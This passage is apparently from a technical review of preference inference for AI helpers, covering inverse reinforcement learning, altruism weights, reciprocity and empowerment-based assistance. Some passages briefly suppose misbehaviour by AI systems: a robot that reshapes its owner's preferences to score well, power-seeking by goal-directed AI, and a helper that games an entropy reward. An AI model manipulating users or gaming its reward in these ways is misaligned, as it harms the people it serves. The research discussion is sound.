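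4. An explanation that people would find reasonable has to record how strong each bias is and where it applies. In one experiment, for instance, irrelevant digits changed what people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. That extra information makes the reasonable explanation longer.

The first three steps hold for any programming language that can express these operations briefly. The last step is a conjecture, supported by evidence that people from different cultures disagree about what is rational, and that even one person's judgement differs between occasions. Part of the conclusion holds without it, because if the reasonable explanation were only as short as the others, the observer would need a reason other than simplicity to choose it.

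The observer therefore needs what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly sensible behaviour. The noisy-choice model already contains one, because it requires β to be positive. With β = −1 and the values of tea and coffee swapped, the formula gives exactly the same probabilities as before. It seems safe to assume that people don't systematically seek what they dislike, and this rules out the coffee lover who always makes tea. But it doesn't settle harder cases, such as someone who keeps smoking after saying they want to stop. They may want to stop and be failing, or may want to smoke and feel unable to admit it. Both explanations describe a roughly sensible person, but they call for different help.

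### A wrong model of mistakes

Even if an observer makes all the necessary assumptions, some may be wrong, and more data can then make it more certain of the wrong answer. Suppose the owner prefers tea, but the coffee is at eye level and she reaches for it 60% of the time without thinking. A robot using the noisy-choice model with β = 1 assumes that any mistakes she makes are random and independent. After ten choices, six of them coffee, it is 88% sure that she prefers coffee. After a hundred choices in the same proportion, it puts the odds at almost 500 million to 1.

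Skalse and Abate worked out which errors of this kind the standard models can tolerate. The perfect-choice model tolerates none. An observer who uses the noisy-choice model can still identify the person's best behaviour if the person's most frequent action in every situation is the best one for them. The coffee example breaks this condition. To recover the full ranking of policies, the observer can be wrong only about β.

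An incorrect discount factor can lead an observer to the wrong conclusion even if the person never makes a mistake. In the house above, a person with γ = 0.5 takes the sofa, because the garden is worth 5 from the hall and the sofa is worth 6. An observer who assumes γ = 0.9 concludes that 0.9 times the garden's reward is less than 6, so the garden must be worth less than 6.7, when it is actually worth 10. Skalse and Abate were surprised by how sensitive the inference is to γ, since researchers usually choose it rather arbitrarily.

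Those results concern guarantees of exact agreement, so a small error in the model of human behaviour might still cause only a small error in the reward. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, measured the distance between the true and inferred rewards and concluded that very mild errors in the model can lead to very large errors in the reward. Their result doesn't show how often this happens. Their longer paper cites experiments by Chan and colleagues (2021), in which errors in the inferred reward were large when the model was wrong and shrank as it improved.

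Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest improving the model by treating many mistakes as a sensible use of limited time and attention. Grabbing the nearest jar saves the effort of looking, so it is weak evidence of a preference. A choice someone thought about longer should count for more. This gives the observer a principled way to predict errors, instead of a possibly incomplete list of known biases. Armstrong and Mindermann had earlier considered similar ideas and thought them extremely difficult to apply.

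### No common unit

Even a perfect inference of one person's utility doesn't show how to compare it with anyone else's. In the noisy-choice formula, β and the values appear only multiplied together, so doubling all of someone's values and halving their β doesn't change their observable behaviour. Under the distance that Skalse and Abate use, a reward function and its double are zero apart, because both rank every policy the same way.

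Suppose Mara picks tea over coffee 88% of the time, Ben picks coffee over tea 73% of the time, and the robot can make only one pot. If both have β = 1, tea is worth 2 more than coffee to Mara and coffee is worth 1 more than tea to Ben, so tea gives the larger total. But perhaps Mara is a careful chooser with β = 2 and Ben a careless one with β = 0.5. Then tea is worth only 1 more to Mara and coffee is worth 2 more to Ben, so coffee gives the larger total. Their choices are equally likely in both cases, so the robot can't tell from those choices alone which drink to make.

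The altruism weight λ has the same problem. In the fetching example, the partner's gain of 4 and loss of 2 were in the same units as the helper's own loss of 1. If the helper halves its estimates of the partner's gains and losses, it must double λ to behave as before. So λ = 1 has no fixed meaning until someone decides how the partner's units compare with the helper's. In most of the earlier games, the researcher made that decision by writing every player's reward in points.

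To compare how strongly different people want something, someone has to add an assumption. If the robot assumes that Mara and Ben choose with equal care, it makes tea. If it scores each person's worst option 0 and best option 1, the choice of drink is a tie, however strongly either of them feels. If it asks how much they would pay, the richer of the two has an advantage. Each rule is workable, but none follows from the observed choices.

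A theorem by the economist John Harsanyi doesn't remove the need for this decision. Suppose that everyone, including the AI system, satisfies the usual axioms of rational choice, and that the system prefers one outcome to another whenever everybody does. By the theorem, the system's utility must then be a weighted sum of the individual utilities, but the theorem doesn't specify the weights. Harsanyi argued separately that they should be equal, but the system can't apply equal weights until the utilities have a common scale. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that different people's utilities can sometimes be compared, but say that such comparisons need a further normative justification.

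### Narrowing the possibilities

Watching someone in several environments removes some of the ambiguity. The robot could tell whether a player values winning or playing by seeing what they do when the odds change. Skalse and Abate cite a result by Cao and colleagues (2021) that combining environments narrows the set of possible rewards in this way. It can't separate wants from mistakes, because a person who always picks what they want least could do so in every environment. (Watching the same person with different companions is a further source of evidence, which the next section covers.)

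A robot can learn more about what someone wants by asking about choices they never get to make. The person in the hall can't choose where to start, but the robot could ask whether they would rather start in the kitchen and walk to the garden or start in the hall and sit on the sofa. Under the original reward, the kitchen option is worth 10 and the hall option 6. Under the reshaped reward, they are worth 0 and 6. An honest answer would therefore tell the robot which of the two rewards fits the person, which it couldn't learn from watching them for any length of time.

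A person's answers are also behaviour, so the robot needs a model of how they relate to what the person wants. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard method for training language models, applies the noisy-choice formula to people's comparisons of the model's outputs. What someone reports can depend on when they are asked, and the wording of the question determines which preference they report. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues imagine asking users whether they would enjoy a language model that can write copyrighted stories. Most might say yes even if they don't think anyone should build one.

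Prior knowledge can rule out strange explanations before the robot observes anything. Few people want to enter a kitchen and be penalised for staying there, so a robot familiar with houses would give the reshaped reward little weight. Skalse and Abate show that in an extreme case, where the observer knows that only one move carries any reward, an incorrect discount factor no longer changes which behaviour is best. A helper can also keep learning while it works and let the person correct it, which is the idea behind assistance games.

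### Inference by language models

Language models have a lot of prior knowledge about human behaviour because they learn from text in which people constantly explain what others do. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that models may learn roughly what words such as "helpful" mean from how people use them, and that researchers could build this knowledge into a more structured model of human decisions. The knowledge might supply some of the normative assumptions that Armstrong and Mindermann say observation can't provide, but it would also include any mistakes about people in the text.

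It is easy to mistake a model that people like for one that understands them individually. *PRISM-X* (2026) has a design that separates the two. Each participant compares four language models without knowing which is which:

- a model with no personalisation;
- a model fine-tuned on many people's preferences pooled together;
- a model fine-tuned with weights for that participant's own preferences;
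- a model personalised through its prompt.

In each of four trials, the participant sends one opening prompt to all four models and judges the replies, then talks to the models side by side for at least two minutes, or about five turns. At the end, participants rank the models by preference, and separately by how likely each is to know their preferences. The important comparison is between the pooled model and the individually tuned one, because if the pooled model does as well, the improvement comes from learning what people in general like. The second ranking shows whether people can recognise a model that has learned about them.

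*From Weights to Words* (2026) tests inference from choices more directly. The method expresses a model's inferences about a person in ordinary language, so that the person can edit them. The study uses moral dilemmas with 450 participants and films with 449, and compares the edited model with a baseline on three measures:

- how accurately it predicts choices held back from fitting;
- whether the participant prefers its summary of their preferences;
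- whether the participant prefers its predictions in cases where the two models disagree.

A person may approve of a flattering summary of what they want even though it predicts their choices badly, or reject an accurate prediction because they don't like what it implies. This mismatch between approval and accuracy is useful to a helper because it shows where the person's choices differ from their view of themselves, and so where the helper ought to ask.

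### People without a fixed utility

The methods so far assume that people have a utility function to find. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that people often have none, because they construct their preferences from reasons and values when a choice comes up. Someone choosing between a democratic country where they risk poverty and a secure one without political freedom may be unable to rank the two, but may not regard them as equal. A single number for each option can't represent that. It is also hard to represent the wish to keep a promise with a reward for each separate moment, because keeping a promise depends on what happened earlier.

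Preferences also change, sometimes because of the observer. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that people form preferences partly through their interactions with AI systems. A system judged only by whether it satisfies people's expressed preferences can then succeed by changing what they want. The robot could offer only tea until its owner stopped asking for coffee, and it would then score well on satisfying requests. A 2026 review, *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, examined 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that most never define values and use preferences as a stand-in.

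One reply is to aim for informed preferences, meaning what the person would want if they knew more or had thought longer. This handles changes in preference that come from learning, and it lets the robot disregard the jar at eye level. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call it only a partial solution, because some changes make a person neither better nor worse informed. Someone may come to value an art form just because they took it up, and more information would not show whether a helper should serve their earlier preference or their later one.

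Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept the other reply, that a fixed utility function can be a good enough approximation for a narrow task. People buying groceries or planning a trip usually know how to trade quality against cost, or time against comfort, and a helper can learn those trade-offs without a theory of everything they value. But a reward learned from someone's shopping is poor evidence about whether they should emigrate. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think a good assistant should help a person facing that kind of choice understand the options, and not claim to know which is best.

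## What if the agents being observed also care about, or dislike, one another?

The people in the last section acted alone, so an observer could treat their actions as evidence of what they wanted for themselves. When other people are present, the same actions can also be meant to help or hinder them. A cook who slides a tomato along the counter may be helping a colleague or may just like a clear workspace, and one who stands in front of the stove may be deliberately blocking someone rather than waiting for soup. An observer who overlooks this will mistake kindness and spite for personal preferences, and a helper that relies on those conclusions will try to satisfy preferences the cooks don't have.

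Villin and Dimitrakakis try to separate the two. In their model each agent has an intrinsic reward, which is what it wants for itself, and an altruism weight λ. In a group of n agents, agent i maximises its effective reward:

R_i = r_i + λ_i/(n − 1) × Σ r_k

where r_i is its own intrinsic reward and the sum runs over the other agents k. Dividing by n − 1 makes λ a weight on the others' average reward. If every agent has λ = −1, the effective rewards add up to zero and the game is pure conflict. If every agent has λ = n − 1, they all maximise the group's total. A pair therefore becomes a perfect team at λ = 1, but a group of five does so only at λ = 4.

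The observer sees the agents' actions and has to work out every r and every λ.

### Why one partner isn't enough

Suppose Ana can pass a tomato to her fellow cook Leo or carry on with her own work. Let u be how much she likes the act of passing, which is negative if she finds it a nuisance. Leo gains 4 from the tomato, so passing is worth u + 4λ more to Ana than carrying on. If she follows the noisy-choice formula with β = 1 and passes the tomato 73% of the time, then u + 4λ = 1. Many pairs of numbers satisfy this equation, but they predict different behaviour with another cook, Iris, who gains only 1 from a tomato:

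| Ana's liking for passing (u) | Ana's λ | Passes to Leo | Passes to Iris |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −0.5 | 73% | 92% |
| 1 | 0 | 73% | 73% |
| −1 | 0.5 | 73% | 38% |
| −3 | 1 | 73% | 12% |

In the first row, Ana would rather Leo went without, but she enjoys passing things enough to do it anyway. In the last row, she finds passing things a great nuisance but does it for Leo's sake. All four rows fit equally well however long the observer watches Ana with Leo. The observer could tell them apart by watching her work a few shifts with Iris.

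The example is simplified because the observer already knows what a tomato is worth to Leo and Iris. Villin and Dimitrakakis prove that the idea still works when the observer has to infer everyone's rewards. To do this, they suppose that the observer has Ana's λ wrong and ask what else the observer could change to hide the mistake.

The observer cannot make up for a wrong estimate of λ by changing its estimate of u, what Ana wants for herself, because the same u has to explain her behaviour with both Leo and Iris. If the estimate of λ is too high by 0.5, the estimate of u has to fall by 2 to explain her behaviour with Leo, but by only 0.5 to explain her behaviour with Iris.

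The observer could change its assumptions about what the partners want. Doubling λ and halving the value of a tomato to both Leo and Iris would leave Ana's predicted behaviour the same. But Leo and Iris also make choices, which would no longer fit the values assumed for them.

The last possibility is the reshaping described in the previous section, which gives a reward earlier or later without changing anyone's best plan. Even an observer who knows every λ can't rule it out by watching a single group. The second partner helps because a partner is part of Ana's environment. If Leo usually puts a tomato in the pot and Iris usually leaves it on the counter, passing a tomato to Leo has a different result from passing it to Iris. A reshaped reward has to assign the same value to Ana's action in both cases. With S possible situations and five actions, the observer has 2S potentials to choose (one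 per situation for each partner) and 5S equations to satisfy. If the two partners behave differently enough, the only solutions add the same constant to all of Ana's rewards, which doesn't affect any choice. In the theorem, "differently enough" is a condition on a matrix's rank, which is roughly the number of equations that aren't repeats of one another.

When every agent appears in two groups that meet this condition, the observer can identify every λ exactly and every intrinsic reward up to a constant. The observer needs to see Ana's partners in different groups too, because unless she is selfish, her behaviour also depends on what they want. One extra agent and three groups can be enough. For example, if three cooks work in pairs, it can be enough to observe all three pairs.

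The second pairing would add nothing if Leo and Iris behaved alike and gained equally from tomatoes. The partners also need to want something that Ana can affect, because otherwise λ multiplies zero. And the theorem assumes a common unit, since all the agents have the same β and the observer knows it. If Leo and Iris were both half as careful as the observer supposed, a tomato would be worth twice as much to each of them, and if Ana's λ seemed to be 0.5, it would really be 0.25.

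### Estimating λ from records

The proof assumes that the observer knows exactly how often each agent takes each action. For real records, which are limited, Villin and Dimitrakakis propose a method that works as follows:

1. For each group, draw many policies that could plausibly have produced the recorded actions.
2. Propose an intrinsic reward and a λ for every agent, using the same values in every group the agent belongs to.
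3. Work out how each agent would respond to its partners' estimated policies under the proposal, according to the noisy-choice formula, and compare this with the agent's own estimated policy. The gap is the difference for the agent that fits worst.
4. Treat proposals with larger gaps as less likely, and repeat, moving towards proposals that fit better.

Villin and Dimitrakakis compare this with a more direct method, which assumes that each group has reached an equilibrium in which agents choose noisily, and recalculates that equilibrium for every proposal. In one set of games, the direct method took over an hour and a half, while the policy-based method took about six minutes. The faster method also works when agents are somewhat out of equilibrium. However, it still needs a standard for sensible behaviour, and they say it is unclear whether their gap captures human irrationality.

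The researchers tested both methods in randomly generated games with 512 states and three players, drawn from a pool of four agents. Each agent's λ was a random number between −5 and 5. They also tested two earlier methods, MAMQL and MAAIRL, which they adapted to estimate λ but not to combine several groups. All methods received 200 records of 1,000 steps, either from one group or split evenly across all four possible groups. Random guessing would give an error of 1.

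| Method | Error in λ, several groups | Error in λ, one group |
|---|---|---|
| Policy-based | 0.024 | 0.352 |
| Direct | 0.040 | 0.059 |
| MAMQL | – | 0.855 |
| MAAIRL | – | 3.313 |

MAAIRL did worse than guessing, even though the researchers gave both earlier methods the true β. The new methods did better partly because they saw several groups, so the right-hand column is the fairer comparison. There, the policy-based method still did better than both earlier methods.

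These errors are squared, which makes small ones look smaller. If random guessing means picking any number between −5 and 5 with equal probability, an error of 0.024 corresponds to a typical miss of about 0.6 in λ. That is accurate enough to tell a devoted agent from a hostile one, but not to tell whether an agent's λ is above or below 1/3, the value at which an agent began to cooperate in the opening Prisoner's Dilemma.

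The direct method's result with one group seems to contradict the theorem that one group is not enough to determine the answer. The method probably did well because the simulated agents were in exactly the equilibrium that it calculates. Like the policy-based method, it also starts from a prior belief about which rewards are likely, which narrows the possibilities further. In four-player games the direct method was much less reliable, and λ was very hard to recover without several groups. Five groups helped a great deal, but adding more involved a trade-off because each group then had fewer records.

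The dependence on prior beliefs is a weakness. When Villin and Dimitrakakis made the prior over rewards nearly flat, so that almost any reward was equally likely at the start, both methods' estimates of intrinsic rewards were no better than guessing. Estimates of λ were more sensitive to the settings than estimates of rewards. Inference was also hard when the agents acted almost at random or almost perfectly. Observing several groups removes an ambiguity that no amount of data from one group could, but the observer still has to start with reasonable expectations.

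### Kind partners from unkind cooks

The kitchen experiment from the first section tests whether these estimates are good enough to build a helper. Three simulated chefs work in pairs to make tomato soup. The first earns a point for delivering soup, the second for cooking and for delivering, and the third for cooking. They can pass each other ingredients or block the pot. Each chef's λ is a random number between −0.25 and 0, so the chefs range from selfish to mildly spiteful.

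Each method received 1,000 records, either all from the first two chefs or split across the three possible pairs. The researchers then replaced one of the first two chefs with an AI partner. The partner maximised the inferred reward of the chef it replaced plus λ times that of the chef who stayed, and the researchers varied λ from −8 to 8. The remaining chef pursued only its own true reward. The researchers compared the remaining chef's welfare with what it would have had beside a partner that knew everyone's true rewards.

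| Method | Error in chefs' λ | Error in rewards | Error in remaining chef's welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy-based, three pairs | 0.008 | 0.016 | 0.025 |
| Policy-based, one pair | 0.076 | 0.225 | 0.330 |
| MAMQL, one pair | 0.080 | 0.330 | 0.450 |
| Copying the chefs' actions | – | – | 0.548 |

When the AI had records from all three pairs, the remaining chef's welfare stayed close to the ideal across the whole range of λ, even though the AI had learned only from chefs who were selfish or worse. With estimates from the existing method MAMQL, a higher λ either did not help the remaining chef or harmed them.

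Suppose, for example, that a soup is worth 4 to Ana, and Leo, whose λ is −0.25, hoards the plates so that she can't serve it. Her loss of 4 is worth 1 to him. An observer who has only seen them together may conclude that Leo likes having plates. If a machine meant to help Leo then takes Ana's place, it brings him plates, and the higher its λ, the more time it spends doing so. Leo wanted the plates only to thwart Ana, so he gains nothing from them and waits longer for the soup he does want.

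The successful partner didn't need an accurate λ for each chef. By the same calculation as before, the λ error of 0.008 means the estimates were typically off by about 0.25, which is as wide as the whole range the chefs' values came from. Estimating λ mattered because it kept spite out of the estimated rewards. Once those rewards were right, the researchers could choose any λ for the AI.

Separating the two also involves deciding what counts as someone's welfare. The AI serves what the chef wants for itself and ignores what the chef wants for others. Few people would object to ignoring the chef's spite, but the same procedure also ignores the chef's kindness. This makes no difference when the chef and the AI are alone in the kitchen. If there were also a trainee whom the chef wanted to see succeed, an AI built this way wouldn't help the trainee on the chef's behalf.

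### When regard depends on the partner

The demonstrators in these experiments were programs that followed the noisy-choice model. The kitchen had 3,420 states, the most that would fit in the graphics card's memory. The method also requires an exact model of how each action changes the state. Two further assumptions limit what researchers could learn about people with it.

Villin and Dimitrakakis assume that the agents know each other's rewards. They consider this reasonable for people who know one another well, and it keeps the agents' behaviour from changing as they learn. But it also means the utilities are hidden only from the observer. A cook who would gladly help but doesn't know her colleague needs a tomato acts just like one who doesn't care, so in this model the observer would give her a λ near zero.

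The observer also assumes that each agent has one λ towards everybody. Suppose Ana finds passing a slight nuisance, with u = −1, and has a λ of 0.5 towards her friend Leo and 0 towards Iris, whom she barely knows. She passes to Leo 73% of the time and to Iris 27% of the time. The observer can fit both figures exactly with λ = 2/3 and u = −5/3, so nothing in the records contradicts a single λ. But the observer would then expect Ana to help a stranger who gains 4 from a tomato 73% of the time, when the true figure is 27%. Records of Ana with more partners would eventually expose the mistake, if the observer checked for it.

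People often do treat friends and strangers differently, and they change their minds about someone who treats them well or badly. In June 2025, Kleiman-Weiner, Vientós and colleagues, in *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind*, described an agent whose regard for others changes in this way. They call it the Bayesian Reciprocator, and it maximises

U_i = R_i + Σ B_ij × R_j

where R_i is its own payoff, the sum runs over the other agents j, and B_ij is its belief, as a probability, that agent j has this same utility function. Its λ towards each partner is therefore its confidence that the partner is a reciprocator too. It starts at 0.5 with a stranger and moves with the evidence.

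Suppose Leo is a reciprocator. Either player can "give", which costs 1 and is worth 3 to the other, or "keep", which does nothing. Leo gives whenever 3B is more than 1, so whenever B is above 1/3. He starts out 50% sure that Ana is also a reciprocator and divides the rest evenly between her being selfish and her being an altruist who values everyone's payoff as much as her own. If each player does the opposite of what they intend one time in twenty, Bayes' rule gives:

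| What Leo sees | Ana is a reciprocator | Ana is selfish | Ana is an altruist | Leo's next move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana gives | 66% | 2% | 33% | Gives |
| Ana keeps | 9% | 86% | 5% | Keeps |
| Leo keeps by mistake, then Ana keeps | 66% | 33% | 2% | Gives |
| Leo keeps by mistake, then Ana gives | 9% | 5% | 86% | Keeps |

Ana does the same thing in the second and third rows, but Leo draws different conclusions because in the third row he has just kept. A reciprocator in Ana's place would have thought him selfish and kept too. To work this out, Leo has to reason about what Ana believes about him. This could go on forever, with each player reasoning about the other's reasoning. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues avoid this by having Leo assume that Ana believes whatever an outsider would believe after seeing everything that both players have seen.

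The fourth row shows that this agent's concern for others is far from unconditional. Ana gives to someone who has just refused her, which only an altruist would do on purpose. Leo's λ towards her then falls to 0.09 under the formula, and he stops giving, though an agent that simply wanted others to do well would have no reason to stop giving to her. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues call their agent a "parochial cooperator" because it values only those it takes to be like itself.

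The conditions do help it survive among selfish agents. In simulated evolution, successful types spread through a population as players copied them. Every interaction was a new game with its own options, costs and benefits, so a rule such as tit-for-tat, which needs actions labelled "cooperate" and "defect", couldn't be applied. Reciprocators became the most common type once pairs met at least three times. With nine meetings, they remained the most common until about 30% of actions were mistakes. When players never met twice but could watch one another, reciprocators still did well if enough interactions were public. But in this setting they were much more sensitive to errors in what players saw, and selfish players took over once about 7.5% of observations were wrong. The players didn't know that they had seen different things, so their beliefs about one another diverged.

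Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues also argue that no agent can fake being a reciprocator without becoming one, because the evidence is the behaviour itself. That holds for the types in their simulations, where selfish players maximise only the payoff of the current game and so quickly reveal that they are selfish. But a selfish agent that plans ahead could give for as long as giving benefited it and stop in the last round. A reciprocator that had never considered such a type would trust it until then.

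Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues assume that agents see everyone's payoffs. They mention that people have different tastes in food or work, but leave this out of their formal model. They therefore infer agents' regard for others when wants are visible. Villin and Dimitrakakis infer wants and regard together, but require the regard to stay fixed. Neither model covers someone who returns favours and whose wants the observer can't see.

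### Altruism learned from people

Real people's regard for others can change within minutes. In a study by Oliveira, Li and colleagues (2025), *Culturally-attuned AI*, 300 adults in the United States played a cooking game. Each participant made onion soup in one half of a kitchen beside another player, which was really a bot. In the first and third rounds, the bot had a long walk to its onions and called for help whenever it passed the bridge between the two halves empty-handed. The participant could leave an onion on the bridge, but doing so took time from making their own soups. In the second round they swapped sides, and the bot helped half of the participants. The participants it helped shared about twice as many onions per soup in the third round as in the first, while the others hardly changed how much they shared.

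The study mainly tested whether an AI agent could learn a group's typical level of altruism by watching it. In the first round, the 110 participants who identified as Latino shared an average of 0.24 onions per soup delivered, and the 190 who identified as White shared 0.14. The standard deviations were 0.28 and 0.21, so sharing varied more within each group than the averages differed between them. Women made up 78% of the White group and 52% of the Latino group, and Oliveira and colleagues note that gender seemed to influence sharing too, so it is hard to say how much of the difference in sharing was cultural.

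The researchers used inverse reinforcement learning to train one agent on each group, with 2,958 records of what participants did after picking up an onion. About one in six ended on the bridge. Each agent learned a reward for each feature of the game. If an onion in the agent's own pot counts as 1, the other player having an onion was worth 0.08 to the agent trained on White participants and 0.27 to the one trained on Latino participants. The latter agent still had the stronger preference for sharing in six new kitchen layouts, without further training.

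Oliveira and colleagues then tested the agents on a donation problem with no kitchen in it. At each of 100 steps, the agent either keeps its money or gives 1 unit to a poorer agent. It starts with 5 units and the other with 2. Both have to pay 1 or 2 units in expenses at every step, and both receive occasional income, though the poorer agent gets less. The researchers scored the agent as follows:

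| Agent | Value of having money itself | Value of the other having money |
|---|---|---|
| Never shares | 1 | 0 |
| Trained on White participants | 1 | 0.08 |
| Trained on Latino participants | 1 | 0.27 |
| Always shares | 1 | 1 |

There was also a penalty of 1 for running out of money. After practising, the agent trained on Latino participants donated more often than the one trained on White participants. Both tended to donate more when they had plenty and the other had run out.

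This is weaker evidence of carry-over than it may seem. The researchers decided by hand that "the other player has an onion" corresponds to "the other has money", and then trained each agent on the new problem using the weights it had already learned. An agent with a larger reward for the other having money could be expected to give more away. The test shows that a learned weight can be useful in a new setting once someone has specified what it applies to, but not that the agent could recognise for itself what helping means there. No people played the donation game, so nobody knows whether Latino participants would have donated more, as Oliveira and colleagues acknowledge.

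The learned weights also have the problem that Ana had with Leo. In the rounds used for training, every participant met the same kind of bot with the same need. Someone might have shared because they wanted the bot to do well, because they enjoyed using the bridge, or because an exclamation mark prompted them to. Any of these motives would raise the reward for the other player having an onion. The theorem suggests varying the partner. If some bots had their own onions close by but called for help just as often, a participant who cared about the bots' scores would share less with them, while one who was only responding to the call would share as much as before.

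Another question is whether a helper should copy the altruism it observes. In the University of Washington's announcement of the study, its senior author, Rajesh Rao, suggests that a company could fine-tune a model on a particular culture's values before deploying it there. Oliveira and colleagues recognise that such a system could also learn the group's prejudices, and propose filters on what it learns and does. Villin and Dimitrakakis's AI partner learns from the chefs what they want, but its designer decides how much weight to give them. If the partner had also copied its λ from those chefs, it would have been selfish at best.

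## Can an agent help without working out what its partner wants?

A person can help a stranger by holding a door open without knowing where the stranger is going, because most places the stranger might be heading are easier to reach with the door open. An agent could help in the same way by giving weight to a measure of its partner's options, rather than estimating the partner's reward, which is hard to get right.

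*Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards* (Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques, 2021) starts from the observation that agents with very different goals tend to need some of the same things, such as resources and access to many places. Safety researchers usually treat this as a danger, because it gives an AI system with almost any goal a reason to seek power. But it also means that a helper who knows nothing about its partner's goal can reasonably bet that giving the partner more options will help.

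They cite a theorem by Turner and colleagues (2019). Suppose going left leads to some set of possible futures, and going right leads to an equivalent set plus some others. Under certain conditions, going right is then the best choice for more reward functions than going left is. The theorem is about most goals, so a particular partner may still need to go left.

### Counting options

Suppose a corridor has seven cells in a row, with a door in the fourth. Nia stands in the third cell and can step left, step right or stay where she is. In two moves she can reach three cells if the door is shut and five if it is open. Franzmeyer and colleagues propose three ways to measure this kind of difference:

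- Discrete choice is the number of states the partner can reach in n steps.
- Entropic choice is the entropy of the partner's state after n steps, which measures how unpredictable that state is. States the partner rarely reaches count for less.
- Immediate choice is the entropy of the partner's next action, which is much quicker to compute.

Empowerment, which Klyubin and colleagues introduced in 2005, measures control. It is the largest amount of information that the partner's next n actions can carry about the state that follows them:

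empowerment = max I(next n actions; state after n steps)

Here I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing the actions reduces uncertainty about the state. The maximum is over all ways of choosing the actions. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. If actions have predictable results, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of reachable states.

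| Nia, two moves ahead | Door shut | Door open |
|---|---|---|
| Discrete choice | 3 cells | 5 cells |
| Entropic choice, if she moves at random | 1.35 bits | 2.20 bits |
| Empowerment | 1.58 bits | 2.32 bits |

Entropic choice and empowerment can differ when chance is involved. If the floor moved Nia to one of the five cells at random whatever she did, her entropic choice would be 2.32 bits and her empowerment would be zero. A helper rewarded for entropic choice could therefore increase its reward by making its partner's surroundings less predictable. Franzmeyer and colleagues accept this weakness because a helper can estimate entropic choice by watching its partner, whereas computing empowerment requires a list of the partner's possible actions and a simulator of the environment.

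A helper that counts its partner's options also makes an assumption about goals, because it acts as though the partner were equally likely to want each reachable state. If Nia's goal is equally likely to be any of the seven cells, opening the door raises the chance that she can reach it in two moves from 43% to 71%. But if she almost certainly wants the first cell, opening the door does almost nothing for her.

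### Helpers trained to widen choice

Franzmeyer and colleagues trained an agent, the leader, to pursue a goal and then froze its policy. They trained one helper to maximise the choices available to the leader, and compared it with another trained on the leader's true reward.

In one grid, the leader's apple was behind a door that stayed open only while the helper stood on a switch. The helper trained on choice held the door open if it looked far enough ahead and gave enough weight to the leader's later choice. It did nothing useful when it looked only a short way ahead and heavily discounted later choice. The helper trained on the true reward always succeeded.

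In a foraging game, two agents had to stand on different sides of an apple to collect it. The leader did about as well with a helper trained to increase the leader's choices as with one trained on the leader's reward. In a game of tag, three choice-trained helpers protected the leader from its pursuers better than reward-trained helpers did. Franzmeyer and colleagues suggest this was because a reward-trained helper learns only when the leader is caught, while a measure of choice gives feedback at every step. Part of the benefit may therefore come from faster feedback, as it did with the guilt penalty in Cleanup.

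Another experiment used a game without any movement. At each step, the helper received one unit of each of three resources to divide between two consumers, each of which used only two of the three. The consumers failed to get what they wanted 34% of the time with a random helper, 8% with a helper trained on their rewards, and between 7% and 8% with helpers trained to give them more choice.

In the foraging and tag games, though, the training program calculated choice directly from the leader's policy. The helper didn't know the leader's reward, but its training signal relied on an exact description of the leader's behavior, which a helper usually wouldn't have for a person. These games also used immediate choice, which is low whenever the leader is sure what to do next, so a helper trained to increase it has some reason to keep the leader undecided.

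### Larger tasks

Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, work with effective empowerment, which is the information that the partner's actual behaviour carries about later states. This is easier to estimate than the maximum over all possible behaviour. They also prove a link to reward for a partner who follows the noisy-choice formula:

√(effective empowerment) ≤ (β/e) × average reward

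Here e is about 2.72, and the average is over all the goals the partner might have. Raising effective empowerment therefore raises the guaranteed minimum for the average reward, and quadrupling effective empowerment doubles that minimum. The partner's average reward may already be well above the minimum, so the theorem doesn't guarantee any improvement. It also assumes that the helper looks far enough ahead, that the partner can reach every state, and that rewards are spread evenly over the states. People's goals aren't spread evenly, since there are some states that hardly anyone wants to reach.

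In the largest experiment, the helper moved ingredients around a simulated kitchen for a cook trained to imitate human players. It was compared with a helper that inferred the cook's reward, one that used an earlier empowerment method called AvE, and one that moved at random.

| Kitchen layout | Effective empowerment | Inferred reward | AvE | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
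| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

Effective empowerment came first in every layout. But the helper that inferred rewards was no better than random in two layouts and much worse than random in the third, so effective empowerment beat a weak version of inference. A better version might have done well.

Effective empowerment has an odd consequence. If a person's next action is certain, it carries no information, so their effective empowerment at that moment is zero, even if they are on their way to exactly what they want. Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, made a training method out of this. Much of what a programmer types is routine and easy to predict, so an assistant can write that part and stop where the programmer has a real decision to make. The method works as follows:

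1. Take a finished program and cut it at a random point.
2. Use a language model to estimate how probable the actual continuation is, one token (a short piece of text) at a time.
3. Keep the longest continuation whose total probability stays above a threshold.
4. Train the assistant to suggest that continuation and then stop.

Suppose the next four tokens have probabilities of 95%, 95%, 95% and 60%. Their combined probability is 86% after three tokens and 51% after four. With a threshold of 80%, about what Ellis and colleagues used in their simulations, the assistant learns to suggest the first three tokens and leave the fourth to the programmer.

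The experiment used 554 competition problems, with one language model as the programmer and a smaller one as its assistant. When Gemma-3-27B was the programmer, a Llama-3.1-8B assistant trained this way led to correct programs for 17.6% of the problems, compared with 7.0% for the best alternative. The advantage was less consistent when Llama-3.3-70B was the programmer. With the same assistant, the figures were 28.2% and 17.0%, but with one based on Qwen3-8B they were 21.8% and 19.8%, a difference about as large as the standard error.

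Eighteen people then tried the trained assistant and an untrained version limited to 20 tokens per suggestion, without knowing which was which.

| | Trained assistant | Untrained assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred for real use | 78% | 22% |
| Suggestions per person | 208 | 333 |
| Average length in characters | 43.6 | 82.2 |
| Suggestions accepted | 8.1% | 6.2% |
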